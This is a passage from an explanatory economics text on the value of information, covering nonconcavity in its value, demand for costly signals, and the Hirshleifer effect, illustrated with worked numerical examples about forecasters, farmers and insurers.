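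The condition is "tight", meaning that no weaker condition covers every decision maker. If the distance does not shrink faster than θ, then under general assumptions some set of payoffs makes the marginal value at zero positive. The bettor who can stake between 0 and 1 is an example, because the value of any signal to that person equals the average distance between posterior and prior. If that distance shrinks only in proportion to θ, the marginal value at zero is positive.

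A particular person can still face a flat start when the condition fails, as the forecaster does. De Lara and Gossner therefore distinguish three types of decision maker. A confident one has a prior well inside the range of beliefs where a single action is best. An undecided one is indifferent between two or more actions at the prior, and a flexible one adjusts the action smoothly with every change in belief.

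They then work out the marginal value for signals that come from watching something for a time θ. Under Brownian observation, the person watches a quantity that fluctuates continuously around a trend that depends on the state. Under Poisson observation, the person watches for separate events, such as breakdowns, that are more frequent in one state than in the other. The table adds the two-valued signal with accuracy 1/2 + θ, at a prior of 1/2.

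| Decision maker | Two-valued signal | Brownian observation | Poisson observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Zero | Zero | Positive if one event can change the best action, otherwise zero |
| Undecided | Positive | Infinite | Positive |
| Flexible | Zero | Positive | Positive |

Brownian observation over a short time θ moves the belief by a distance roughly proportional to √θ. The flexible person's gain is proportional to the square of that distance, and so to θ, while the undecided person's gain is proportional to the distance, and so to √θ. Since √θ divided by θ grows without limit as θ falls to zero, the undecided person's marginal value of observation is infinite at zero, although the total value of a short observation is small.

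Poisson observation usually changes the belief only slightly, because nothing happens in most short intervals, but the belief jumps when an event occurs. In the three-action problem, suppose that events arrive once an hour in state 1 and three times an hour in state 2. A single event moves the belief from 1/2 to 0.75, where the safe action is still best, so the marginal value of watching is zero at zero observation time. If events instead arrive six times an hour in state 2, a single event moves the belief to about 0.86. The bet on state 2 is then worth about 2.14, compared with 2 for the safe action. Events arrive 3.5 times an hour on average, so watching is worth about 0.5 an hour from the first moment, even though the safe action is clearly best at the starting belief.

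The owner in De Lara and Gossner's insurance problem can be any of the three types: confident well below the threshold for buying cover, undecided at it, and flexible above it. Suppose the owner of a riverside house can watch the water level, which fluctuates continuously. Watching for a hundred times as long typically moves the owner's belief about ten times as far, provided both periods are short. This makes the information about a hundred times as valuable to an owner above the threshold, but only about ten times as valuable to one at it. An owner well below the threshold gains almost nothing from watching for either period.

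The result could be different if the risk were burglary and the evidence came as break-ins on the same street. A single break-in might persuade an uninsured owner to buy insurance. Even one day of watching would then have some value, because there would be a small chance of news strong enough to act on.

### Can new units remove the flat start?

For the forecaster, a change of units seems to be enough to remove the nonconcavity. A two-valued signal with precision θ is worth θ², which has zero slope at θ = 0. If we measure the signal by x = θ² instead, its value is x, a straight line with a slope of 1, even though the signal and the decision are unchanged.

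Chade and Schlee reply that someone choosing how much information to acquire cares about its value minus its cost, so gross value is the wrong thing to look at. Suppose each unit of θ costs the forecaster 0.1.

| θ | x = θ² | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | −0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
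| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Net value dips below zero before it rises, whether we label the rows by θ or by x, because relabelling does not change the order of the signals or the value and cost of each. In units of x, the value is a straight line, but the cost is 0.1√x, which rises very steeply at first.

Chade and Schlee prove that if the net value of information has a dip under one labelling of the signals, it has a dip under any relabelling that covers the same range and keeps the signals in the same order. A dip must occur whenever the marginal value of information is zero at θ = 0, its marginal cost there is positive, and some larger amount is worth its cost.

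This answers the objection about units, but it relies on an assumption about costs. If the forecaster paid 0.1 per unit of x, as they might when buying observations one at a time, net value would be 0.9x, with no dip. So the flat start matters to a buyer only if costs initially rise faster than value, and the theorem alone does not imply that they do.

### The best signal of each size

Whitmeyer (2025), in *A concavity in the value of information*, the published version of *Call the Dentist!*, instead measures the size of a signal by how far it moves beliefs on average, using a divergence. A divergence is a formula for how far one belief is from another, such as the squared distance. For each size, the person chooses the signal most valuable for the decision they face. The value of information is then concave in signal size over its whole range, and its marginal value at zero is positive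 unless all information is useless.

To prove this, suppose a coin toss decides whether a person sees the best signal of size 0.02 or the best signal of size 0.06. This signal has an average size of 0.04, and its value is the average of the two values. The best signal of size 0.04 must be worth at least that much, so the curve never lies below a chord between two of its points, which means it is concave. A concave curve that starts at zero and later becomes positive cannot start flat.

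In the three-action problem with a prior of 1/2, a two-valued signal with accuracy 0.6 moves the belief by 0.1 in either direction. Its size, measured by expected squared distance, is 0.01, and it is worth nothing. Another signal of the same size is an alarm that never sounds in state 2 and sounds one time in thirteen in state 1. When it sounds, the person learns that the state is 1 and receives 3 instead of 2. When it stays silent, the probability of state 2 rises only to 0.52. The alarm sounds with probability 1/26, so it is worth about 0.038.

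Small signals in this problem are worth even more per unit of size if they occasionally lower the belief to 1/6 instead of 0. The value of such signals starts at 4.5 per unit. Learning the state for certain has a size of 0.25 and is worth 0.75, which is only 3 per unit.

Whitmeyer also considers the least valuable signal of each size, as if an adversary were choosing. The coin-toss mixture of two such signals is worth the average of their values, and the worst signal of the mixture's size can be worth no more than this, so the curve is now convex. A convex curve is also concave only if it is a straight line, which is why Whitmeyer finds that the adversarial measure almost never gives a concave value. In the three-action problem, the worst signal is worth nothing at any size up to 0.05, a fifth of the size of full information. The forecaster's problem is one of the rare exceptions. With squared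 distance as the measure, every signal is worth exactly its size, so the best and worst signals of each size are worth the same and the curve is a straight line.

Whitmeyer's result is consistent with Chade and Schlee's claim that no relabelling can help, because their claim is about a fixed family of signals and Whitmeyer lets the person pick a different kind of signal at each size. If we measure the two-valued signals in the three-action problem by their size and allow no others, they are still worth nothing until accuracy reaches 2/3, which is a size of about 0.028. The flat start disappears only when the person can replace a two-valued signal with something like the alarm.

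Chade and Schlee doubt that any general result could guarantee diminishing returns for a fixed family of signals. Suppose that no reading can push the belief below 0.3 at low precision, but some reading can at higher precision. For a person whose best action changes only when the belief falls below 0.3, the signal is worth nothing at low precision and something at higher precision, so its value is not concave. Chade and Schlee think the range of possible posteriors typically widens in this way when signals have finitely many readings. They concede that their own conditions for a flat start are strong, since these severely restrict the available signals.

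Whitmeyer's result is therefore most useful where people can freely choose what they learn. A firm that commissions a survey can choose questions to suit its decision, and may prefer a survey that seldom affects the decision but settles it when it does. A doctor who can only increase a scanner's resolution doesn't have that choice, and the first improvements may not change the treatment.

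## What does the nonconcavity do to the demand for information?

Someone who can only buy more or less of one kind of signal may face an all-or-nothing choice. Take the forecaster whose two-valued signal is worth θ², and suppose that each unit of precision costs c. Precision can be anything from 0 (pure noise) to 1/2 (certainty), so the forecaster chooses θ to maximise

θ² − cθ

Economists usually solve such a problem by setting marginal value equal to price. The marginal value is 2θ, so θ = c/2. At a price of 0.4, the forecaster would pay 0.08 for a precision of 0.2 and get information worth only 0.04. No other purchase at that price loses as much, because the rule gives the point where the graph of net value is level, which is the bottom of a U-shaped graph.

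The best choice must be at one end of the range. Buying nothing yields 0 and buying certainty yields 1/4 − c/2, which is positive only if c is below 1/2. So the forecaster buys certainty at a price of 0.49 and buys nothing at 0.51.

This illustrates two of the consequences that Radner and Stiglitz drew, as Chade and Schlee report them: people do not buy small quantities of information, and the demand for information is a discontinuous function of its price. Neither depends on the formula θ². Whenever value starts flat and every unit has the same positive price, the first units reduce net value, so a buyer must buy enough to recover that loss or buy nothing. Sellers have a related problem, because a signal with half the precision is worth only a quarter as much to the forecaster. Bagh and Kusunose discuss the difficulty of designing price discrimination schemes for signals of different quality.

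Radner and Stiglitz also concluded that people will tend to specialise in producing information. Suppose the forecaster produces the signal instead of buying it, and each unit of precision takes time that would otherwise earn c. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the forecaster spends all of the available time on research or none of it. If one person could earn 0.4 elsewhere and another 0.6, the person with the lower wage does only research and the other does none.

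### Markets and the size of firms

A competitive equilibrium requires a price at which supply equals demand. No such price exists if there is one forecaster and sellers offer 0.2 units at a price of 1/2 and slightly more or less at nearby prices. With a hundred identical forecasters and 20 units offered at a price of 1/2, that price is an equilibrium. Each forecaster is then indifferent between buying half a unit, which gives certainty, and buying nothing, so 40 can buy half a unit each and the other 60 can buy nothing.

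In *Informational Economies of Scale*, Wilson (1975) found that better information justifies a larger scale of operations, which in turn justifies better information. This feedback can leave a firm with no best size, even if physical production has no economies of scale, and a larger number of buyers does not solve the problem.

To see how, suppose a firm does not know the best setting for its machines. Each unit of output earns 0.5 minus the squared error in the setting. Without tests the expected squared error is 1, and n tests, at a cost of 1 each, reduce it to 1/(1 + n). A firm that makes x units therefore expects a profit of

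x(0.5 − 1/(1 + n)) − n

The best number of tests is √x − 1 (for x of at least 1).

| Output | Tests | Profit | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 9 | 31 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 19 | 161 | 0.40 |

A test costs the same no matter how many units the firm makes, but its result improves all of them. Profit per unit keeps rising with output, so the firm always wants to grow. If competition cut the 0.5 to any smaller positive number, a large enough firm would still make a profit and want to expand without limit. At zero or below, no firm would produce. So no price would lead a price-taking firm to choose a finite, positive output.

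Behringer (2021), in *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, describes the same all-or-nothing pattern in Wilson's work, where a firm buys either no signals or infinitely many. In the machine example, the returns to testing diminish from the first test if output is fixed. The increasing returns come from using the same information on more output, so measuring information by the number of observations, which often removes the flat start, does not help here.

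### Monitoring workers and experimenting with prices

Employers buy information when they monitor workers. Suppose an employer cannot see a worker's effort e, but has a record equal to θe plus random noise with variance 1. Each unit of effort produces one unit of output, and effort costs the worker e²/2. If pay rises by b for each unit on the record, the worker chooses e = bθ. But pay now also depends on luck, and suppose the worker needs an extra b²/2 to accept that risk. Since b = e/θ, the total gain to employer and worker is

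e − e²/2 − e²/(2θ²)

With the best choice of e, this comes to θ²/(2(1 + θ²)), which is flat at θ = 0. When monitoring is weak, pay must depend heavily on the record to affect effort, which exposes the worker to a lot of risk. Monitoring with θ = 0.1 is worth about 0.005, and with θ = 1 it is worth 0.25. A supervisor who can divide a total θ of 1 between two such workers gains 0.25 by watching only one of them, but 0.2 by watching both half as closely. Chade and Schlee cite Singh (1985) for the wider point that the nonconcavity can affect how production is organised when employers need to monitor.

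The nonconcavity has caused particular trouble for models of firms that learn by experimenting with prices. In Chade and Schlee's example of a firm that learns from its sales, a price gap of θ yields information worth θ²/(1 + θ²). Suppose each unit of the gap costs the firm 0.4 in profit today. Marginal value then equals marginal cost at two gaps, about 0.22 and 1.21. The smaller gap loses 0.04 overall, while the larger one gains 0.11. A firm that tried only small gaps would wrongly conclude that experimenting is unprofitable.

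If the cost rises to 0.5 per unit, the firm is indifferent between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, but a gap of 1/2 would lose 0.05. When several firms learn about demand while competing, a small change in one firm's price can therefore make another firm's best experiment jump from no price cut to a large one. Chade and Schlee point out that such a model may have no equilibrium in which each firm chooses a definite price. The usual existence proofs require any choice between two equally good replies to be just as good, but here it is worse.

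These examples assume that today's most profitable price reveals nothing about demand. If that price is already somewhat informative, moving slightly away from it costs almost nothing, because profit is flat at its peak. The firm then gains from experimenting at least a little if the move makes sales more informative at a positive rate.

### When information is cheap

The jump in demand matters less when each observation costs little compared with what is at stake. Moscarini and Smith study a buyer who decides in advance how many independent observations to buy at a constant price. In their model, there are finitely many states and actions, each state has a single best action, and no observation rules out any state. They prove that the marginal value of observations eventually falls, even if it rises at first.

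The three-action problem shows the pattern. The example uses a prior of 1/2 and the same normal observations as before, with mean 0 in state 1 and mean 1 in state 2.

| Observation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 11th | 21st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 0.113 | 0.117 | 0.091 | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The second observation adds slightly more than the first, so at a price of 0.114 it pays to buy two observations but not one. From then on, returns diminish. After many observations the person almost always knows which action is best, and another one helps only if the evidence so far is misleading. The probability of this shrinks almost geometrically, at a rate that depends on how much the distributions of the readings overlap. For two states with densities f₁ and f₂, Moscarini and Smith measure the overlap by

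ρ = minimum over t between 0 and 1 of ∫ f₁(x)ᵗ f₂(x)¹⁻ᵗ dx

The closer ρ is to 1, the harder it is to tell the states apart. In the example it is e^(−1/8), or about 0.88. With n observations, for large n,

shortfall from the value of full information ≈ Kρⁿ/√n

value of one more observation ≈ K(1 − ρ)ρⁿ/√n

where K depends on the prior, the payoffs and the signal. The formula implies that the 21st observation should be worth 0.20 times as much as the 11th, and the true ratio is 0.21.

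Setting the value of one more observation equal to its price c and taking logarithms gives Moscarini and Smith's "law of large demand". At low prices, the number of observations bought is approximately

log c ÷ log ρ

This ratio is better at predicting changes in demand than its level. In the example the buyer takes about 20 observations at a price of 0.004 and about 37 at a tenth of that price, while the ratio gives 44 and 63. A fuller formula,

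(log c + ½ log(log c ÷ log ρ) − log(K(1 − ρ))) ÷ log ρ

is within one observation of the true demand once the price is low enough.

For large enough samples, everyone prefers the signal with the lower ρ, even when Blackwell's order does not rank the two signals. The required sample size depends on the person's prior and payoffs. At low prices, people buy fewer observations of the lower-ρ signal because they need fewer to decide. When there are more than two states, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines ρ.

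The logarithmic formula assumes finitely many states and actions. A forecaster who estimates a normally distributed quantity can always improve the estimate a little, and n observations are worth n/(1 + n). At a price of c per observation, the forecaster buys 1/√c − 1 of them, which is 49 when c is 0.0004 and 499 when the price falls to a hundredth of that. In the three-action problem, the same price cut adds fewer than 40 observations.

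Keppo and colleagues (2008) connect the small purchases that Radner and Stiglitz studied with the large ones in Moscarini and Smith's law. They assume two states, two actions and normally distributed information that the buyer can acquire in any amount. In this setting, the marginal value of information rises and then falls. They derive explicit formulas by applying the mathematics of option pricing to beliefs instead of share prices.

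In a simple case, the right action pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0. With the same normal observations as before, n of them are worth

(1 − p)Φ(√n/2 − ℓ/√n) + pΦ(√n/2 + ℓ/√n) − max(p, 1 − p)

where ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At p = 0.2, the buyer takes nothing at prices above about 0.022. Just below that price they buy about three observations, for a total of about 0.07. In the 2005 working-paper version, Keppo and colleagues found that the smallest worthwhile outlay averages more than 2.5% of the payoff at stake.

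Demand also depends on how unsure the buyer is. At a price of 0.02, a person with p = 1/2 buys about 5.8 observations, one with p = 0.2 buys about 3.7, and one with p = 0.1 buys none. Keppo and colleagues call this demand "hill-shaped" in beliefs. When the price is just low enough for someone to buy, a further 1% cut raises the quantity by more than 1%. As the price approaches zero, a 1% cut has almost no effect, because the buyer already knows nearly everything that matters to the choice.

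### Buying from several sources

A source that is worthless by itself can be worth buying with another. In the three-action problem with a prior of 1/2, a two-valued signal with accuracy 0.6 never changes the person's action. But if two such independent signals both read "1", the probability of state 2 falls to about 0.31, and betting on state 1 becomes better than playing safe. The pair is worth 0.02, so someone who expects to receive one signal free would pay up to 0.02 for the other. Similarly, *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* finds that a promise of free information later can lead people to acquire more information now.

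In the example from Shah and colleagues, source A alone never changes the action, but it makes source B more valuable. The three states have prior probabilities 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11.

| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Payoff in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Bet on state 2 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Safe | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Source A reads "state 1" with probability 3/4 if the state is 1 and 1/4 otherwise. Source B does the same for state 2. Without A, the person bets on state 2 when B reads "state 2" and otherwise takes the safe option.

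That bet is a mistake in state 1, where it pays 0 and the safe action pays 3. If A has pointed to state 1, the person does better to play safe even when B points to state 2. Avoiding those bad bets raises the average value of B from 3/44 to 15/176.

A cannot reduce B's average value here. Seeing both sources is worth the value of A alone plus the average value of B after A. If A's readings always leave the belief inside the region where one action is best, A alone is worth nothing, so B after A is worth as much on average as the pair. The pair is worth at least as much as B alone, because the person could ignore A.

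Once A can change the action by itself, this argument no longer applies, and the sources may become substitutes. With the same payoffs and sources but prior probabilities of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, each source alone is worth 2.5. After A, B is worth only about 0.09 on average, because both mainly help the person choose between betting on state 1 and betting on state 2. But sources that can each change the action need not be substitutes. With prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/6 and 7/12, each source has value alone, and seeing A first raises the value of B from 1/16 to 9/64.

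Successive observations of the same thing can also be substitutes. Behringer models a monopolist that learns about a growing market from noisy sales, and finds that a further signal can become more valuable when the signals are noisier. Noisier past signals also leave the firm more to learn from the next one. Behringer concludes that less precise information can benefit the firm, but a firm that received more precise signals throughout could always add noise to them, so its expected profit would be at least as high.

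## How can an early public announcement destroy insurance?

Someone who decides alone can ignore a signal and act as they would have without it. People who share risks may not be able to, because the others have seen the signal too. If news about a risk arrives before they have agreed to share it, all of them can be worse off on average, because agents "cannot insure against events that are no longer uncertain," as Hatchondo (2005) writes in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. According to Hatchondo, Jacques Drèze was the first to notice that information could have negative value, and Hirshleifer put the argument into a model of a whole economy.

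### Two farmers and a forecast

Suppose one farmer owns a field on a hill and another owns a field in the valley. In a wet year, the hill field yields 100 sacks of grain and the valley field yields nothing. In a dry year, the yields are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they consume.

If the farmers agree in advance to share whatever grows, each is sure of 50 sacks and a utility of 7.07. Suppose instead that a forecaster who is never wrong announces the season's weather before they make this agreement. If the year will be wet, the hill farmer knows he will have 100 sacks, and the valley farmer can offer him only a share of a crop that will fail, so they make no deal. One farmer ends up with a utility of 10 and the other with 0, so before the announcement each had an expected utility of 5. A certain 25 sacks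 would give the same utility, so 25 sacks is the gamble's certain equivalent.

Each farmer would therefore give up as much as half of the assured 50 sacks to keep the announcement from coming first. The announcement does not change the total harvest of 100 sacks, and each farmer still consumes 50 on average. The farmers lose only because their consumption now varies with the weather. They would have learned the season eventually, but the forecaster told them before they could make a contract.

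The announcement lowers ex ante welfare, or expected utility judged before anyone knows what the forecast will be. Once the forecast is out, one farmer is better off. In a wet year the hill farmer's utility is 10 instead of 7.07, a gain of 2.93, while the valley farmer loses all 7.07. Beforehand, both farmers would vote against hearing the forecast.

The forecast does harm only if the farmers also face different risks. If both fields did well in wet years and failed in dry ones, neither farmer could insure the other, and an early forecast would not harm them. Hirshleifer's corn example works the same way, because everyone in it has the same endowment.

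### When the forecast can be wrong

An imperfect forecast leaves some risk to share. Suppose the forecast is correct with probability q, and the farmers can trade wet and dry claims after hearing it. A wet claim delivers one sack if the year is wet and nothing if it is dry. A dry claim delivers one sack if the year is dry and nothing if it is wet. The hill farmer starts with 100 wet claims and the valley farmer with 100 dry claims.

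If the forecast is "wet", the probability of a wet year rises to q. The market price becomes q for a wet claim and 1 − q for a dry one. At these prices each claim costs what it pays on average, so a risk-averse person buys equal numbers of both. Both farmers can do this because there are 100 claims of each kind. The hill farmer's endowment is worth 100q, which buys 100q claims of each kind and provides 100q sacks whatever the weather. The valley farmer consumes 100(1 − q) sacks.

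Without a forecast, the farmers would swap 50 wet claims for 50 dry ones. After a "wet" forecast with accuracy 0.8, the hill farmer trades only 20 wet claims for 80 dry ones. Both farmers are then fully insured against the forecast being wrong, but neither was insured against which forecast would be announced.

Before the forecast, each farmer is equally likely to be the favoured one, so expected utility is

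½√(100q) + ½√(100(1 − q))

Squaring this gives the certain equivalent:

25(1 + 2√(q(1 − q)))

| Accuracy q | Favoured farmer consumes | Other farmer consumes | Certain equivalent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 47.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

A forecast that is only slightly informative does little harm. If its accuracy is 1/2 + θ, the loss is about 50θ² when θ is small. The loss therefore has zero slope at θ = 0, as the value of information does in Radner and Stiglitz's theorem. But the theorem concerns one person's choice, and the slope is zero here for a different reason. Two farmers who would otherwise consume the same amount value an extra sack equally, so a forecast that shifts a little grain from one to the other takes about as much utility from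 the loser as it gives to the winner.

The flat start depends on the utility function being smooth. Suppose instead that each farmer owes a rent of 50 sacks, and that each sack short of the rent lowers utility by twice as much as each sack above the rent raises it. The forecast leaves one farmer 100θ sacks above the rent and the other 100θ below it. The certain equivalent falls by 25θ sacks, so even a very weak forecast does harm in proportion to its precision.

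Both farmers can also lose when the odds are unequal. Suppose four years in five are wet, with the original square-root utility. With no forecast, the farmers trade so that the hill farmer gets a sure 80 sacks and the valley farmer a sure 20. If a perfect forecast comes before they trade, the hill farmer's expected utility is 8, equivalent to a sure 64 sacks, and the valley farmer's is 2, equivalent to a sure 4. Each loses the equivalent of 16 sacks. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proves that better information makes everyone worse off in a much wider class of economies.

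### What happens to the single-person theorem

The theorem that free information never has negative value assumes that a person can still do, after seeing the signal, what they would have done without it. Without the forecast, the farmers would have swapped 50 wet claims for 50 dry ones. If either could still insist on this swap, they could ignore the forecast and be sure of 50 sacks. But both farmers must agree to it, and after a "wet" forecast with accuracy 0.8, the hill farmer would be giving up claims worth 40 sacks for claims worth 10.

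The news changes the terms on which others will trade, and so changes each farmer's options. The valley farmer gains nothing by refusing to listen to the forecast, because the hill farmer has heard it and will ask for the new price.

Sulganik and Zilcha, in *The Value of Information*, give a condition under which Blackwell's theorem still holds when the available choices depend on the signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone can produce the second by scrambling the first. They prove that the more informative signal remains at least as good if any choice available after a scrambled reading is also available after every original reading that could have produced it. The farmers' case does not meet this condition, because the even swap is available after a useless forecast but not after a good one.

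In one of Sulganik and Zilcha's examples, a firm must decide how much to produce for export before it knows the exchange rate. The rate is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the firm's utility is the logarithm of its profit. Suppose making x units costs x²/200 and each unit sells abroad for one unit of foreign currency.

| | No news before production | Exchange rate announced before production |
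|---|---|---|
| No futures market | 135 | 165 |
| Futures market | 200 | 165 |

The entries are certain equivalents of profit. Without a futures market, the announcement helps because the firm can match its output to the rate, producing 100, 200 or 300 units. With a futures market and no announcement, the firm produces 200 units, sells the proceeds in advance at a rate of 2, and earns a certain 200. If the announcement comes first, nobody will buy the currency in advance at any rate but the true one, and profit is 50, 200 or 450. This averages 233, but the firm would rather have the certain 200. The announcement therefore raises the firm's certain equivalent by 30 when it cannot insure and lowers it by 35 when it can.

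### Before or after the contract

Hirshleifer makes the argument in words in section V of his 1971 paper, for a world of pure exchange, where people can trade goods but not produce them. He compares two timings. In one, the announcement comes before any trade. News that a particular state will occur then enriches people who started with many claims on that state. It also benefits people who would otherwise have spent their wealth on claims that turn out to be worthless.

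Nobody can tell beforehand whom the news will favour, so the prospect of an announcement adds what Hirshleifer calls a "distributive risk" to the existing risk about which state will occur. A community of risk-averse people "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the state before they trade. Hirshleifer adds that if people also produce goods, the gain from better investment must be weighed against this risk.

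In the other timing, people trade before the announcement and can trade again after it. They have already insured when the news arrives, so what they originally owned no longer matters, and Hirshleifer concludes that they have no reason to seek or avoid the news. Hirshleifer considers this timing more realistic than the one that produces the Hirshleifer effect, since trading and the arrival of news both go on all the time. In the paper's summary, Hirshleifer also suggests that a dislike of news is probably less important than the opposite tendency of people who disagree about the future, who may each pay for news because they expect it to prove them right.

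The farmers can avoid the harm by signing a contract before the forecast is announced. Suppose they agree to split whatever grows, and then hear that the year will be wet. The hill farmer will harvest 100 sacks and owes 50, so both consume 50. The contract doesn't need to mention the forecast. If the forecast is imperfect, they have no reason to trade again after it, because each already holds claims to 50 sacks in a wet year and 50 in a dry year, and equal holdings are still best at the new prices.

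The forecast is then harmless, but it is also useless. Smith's lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4*, give the general conditions for this result, which Hakansson, Kunkel and Ohlson established. Markets must be complete, so that people can buy a claim for every state, and everyone must agree on how to interpret the news. People who have traded under those conditions do not trade again when the news arrives. The economist Marshall, whom Hatchondo quotes, also concluded that news has no value if insurance comes first, and that if the news comes first, people can afford to pay "to suppress the news or to delay its arrival".

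Signing before the forecast works only if the contract is enforceable. In a wet year, the hill farmer could keep 50 more sacks by backing out after the forecast. If nothing prevents this, the contract is no better than having none.

The farmers could also insure against the forecast. With an accuracy of 0.8, the forecast leaves the favoured farmer with 80 sacks and the other with 20. If they agree beforehand that the favoured one will pay the other 30, each can trade at the new prices and still consume 50. Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, describe a similar result that Cochrane published in 1995. A series of one-year health insurance contracts can give full protection, even though each year's price depends on the customer's health, if every contract also insures against changes in health. Customers and insurers must both be able to commit to the payments,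 perhaps by posting a bond, because otherwise a customer who gets good news has a reason to leave.

Many people have no chance to insure before an announcement. Smith's standard example is announcing who has a disease before anyone has written an insurance contract. Stock markets are less exposed to this problem because investors trade often and can share risks between announcements. But Smith points out that people enter the market at different times, for instance when they get their first job, and cannot have insured against earlier news. Some risks also have no market.

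### When only one side is informed

Information can also ruin an insurance market through adverse selection, in which customers know more about their own risks than the insurer does and those with the highest risks buy the most cover. The farmers' problem is different because both farmers hear the forecast and prices fully reflect it.

A variation on the example shows both problems. Suppose there are many farmers, half with good land and half with poor land. As before, a crop yields 100 sacks if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 on good land and 0.2 on poor land. Crops succeed or fail independently, so competing insurers with many customers can predict their total payments and sell full cover at cost.

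| Who knows the quality of the land | Good-land farmer | Poor-land farmer | Certain equivalent before anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 for certain | 50 for certain | 50 |
| Farmers and insurers | 80 for certain | 20 for certain | 45 |
| Farmers only | 100 or 0, uninsured | 20 for certain | 38.9 |

If nobody knows the quality of the land, insurers treat all of it as average. After a public soil test, they offer better terms for good land and worse terms for poor land. Every farmer still buys full cover against a failed crop, but none has cover against the test result, so before the result is known, each is worse off by 5 sacks. This is the Hirshleifer effect, and the numbers are the same as for a forecast with accuracy 0.8.

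If only the farmers learn the result, insurers cannot tell which farmers have good land. An offer of 50 sacks to everyone would attract only the farmers with poor land, because a farmer with good land values going uninsured as much as a certain 64 sacks. Insurers would lose money on that offer, so they cut it to 20, and the farmers with good land go uninsured.

Insurers could win back some of the good-land farmers with a policy too small to tempt the others. The most they could offer at cost is about 9.7 sacks after a failed crop, in return for 2.4 after a good one. This raises the certain equivalent to 42.2, still below 45. *Monopolistic Insurance and the Value of Information* (2015) finds the same order for competitive insurance in general, with customers doing best when nobody is informed and worst when only they are.

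Disclosure can therefore help or harm, depending on who already knows the quality of the land. Publishing the soil tests raises the certain equivalent from 42.2 to 45 if the farmers know the quality and the insurers do not, but lowers it from 50 to 45 if nobody knows.

The insurer can bear the loss instead of its customers. *Monopolistic Insurance and the Value of Information* is mainly about a single insurer that can charge each customer the most they would pay. This insurer leaves an uninformed farmer with a guaranteed 25 sacks, which is no better for the farmer than being uninsured, and keeps another 25 on average. After a public soil test, it must leave 64 sacks to a farmer with good land and 4 to one with poor land, and it keeps an average of only 16 from each. The farmers' expected utility is 5 with or without the test, so the insurer bears the whole loss.

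Governments sometimes respond to the risk of bad news by forbidding insurers to base prices on it. Handel and colleagues use the term "reclassification risk" for the risk that a change in a person's health will change their premium. A ban on pricing by health removes that risk but makes adverse selection likely, because insurers must act as if they did not know what their customers know. If the farmers' insurers had to ignore the soil tests, farmers with good land would again turn down an offer of 50 sacks. Compulsory full cover at a single price would keep them in the market and guarantee everyone 50 sacks, even with the test results public.

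## Why can information pay its owner and yet be worth nothing to society?

When everyone hears a forecast before trading, prices adjust at once and nobody can profit from it, but someone who hears it alone can trade at the old prices and may gain a great deal. Hirshleifer's main argument in 1971 was that the prospect of this gain can lead people to spend money on information that is worth nothing to the community.

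### One person learns about the harvest

Everyone in Hirshleifer's example has the same endowment of corn: 100 units now, and either 200 units next year in state a or 80 in state b. State a has probability 0.6. Nobody can plant or store corn, so this is pure exchange. Each person's expected utility is

log c₀ + 0.6 log c_a + 0.4 log c_b

where c₀ is corn eaten now and c_a and c_b are corn eaten next year in each state. With no information, this comes to 9.5370.

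People can trade claims to next year's corn, but because they are all alike, prices must leave everyone willing to keep what they have. With logarithmic utility, one more unit of corn now adds about 1/100 to utility, and a claim to one unit in state a adds about 0.6/200. That claim therefore costs 0.6 × 100/200, or 0.3 units of current corn. By the same reasoning, a claim to one unit in state b costs 0.4 × 100/80, or 0.5. At these prices, each person's wealth is 100 + 60 + 40 = 200 units of current corn.

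Suppose one person learns that state a will occur. Their 80 claims to state b are now worthless, but nobody else knows this, so the claims still sell for 0.5 units of current corn each. The 40 units raised are enough to buy 133.3 more claims to state a. If the person instead learns that state b will occur, they sell 200 claims to state a for 60 units and buy 120 more claims to state b. Before they learn which state will occur, their expected utility with these trades is 10.2100.

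They can do even better by speculating. If they learn that state a will occur, they spend their whole wealth of 200 on 666.7 claims to state a and then tell everyone. The price of those claims rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so their wealth rises to 333.3. If they learn that state b will occur, they buy 400 claims to state b, the price rises from 0.5 to 1.25 once they share the news, and their wealth reaches 500. They then trade some of the claims for corn to eat now.

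| Who learns the state | Corn now and next year in state a | Corn now and next year in state b | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 and 200 | 100 and 80 | 9.5370 |
| One person, without speculating | 100 and 333.3 | 100 and 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who speculates | 166.7 and 333.3 | 250 and 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everyone | 100 and 200 | 100 and 80 | 9.5370 |

If everyone learns the state before trading, prices move just as far, but nobody gains. Everyone wants to sell the same worthless claims, and there are no buyers. Each person consumes their own endowment, as they would have without the news.

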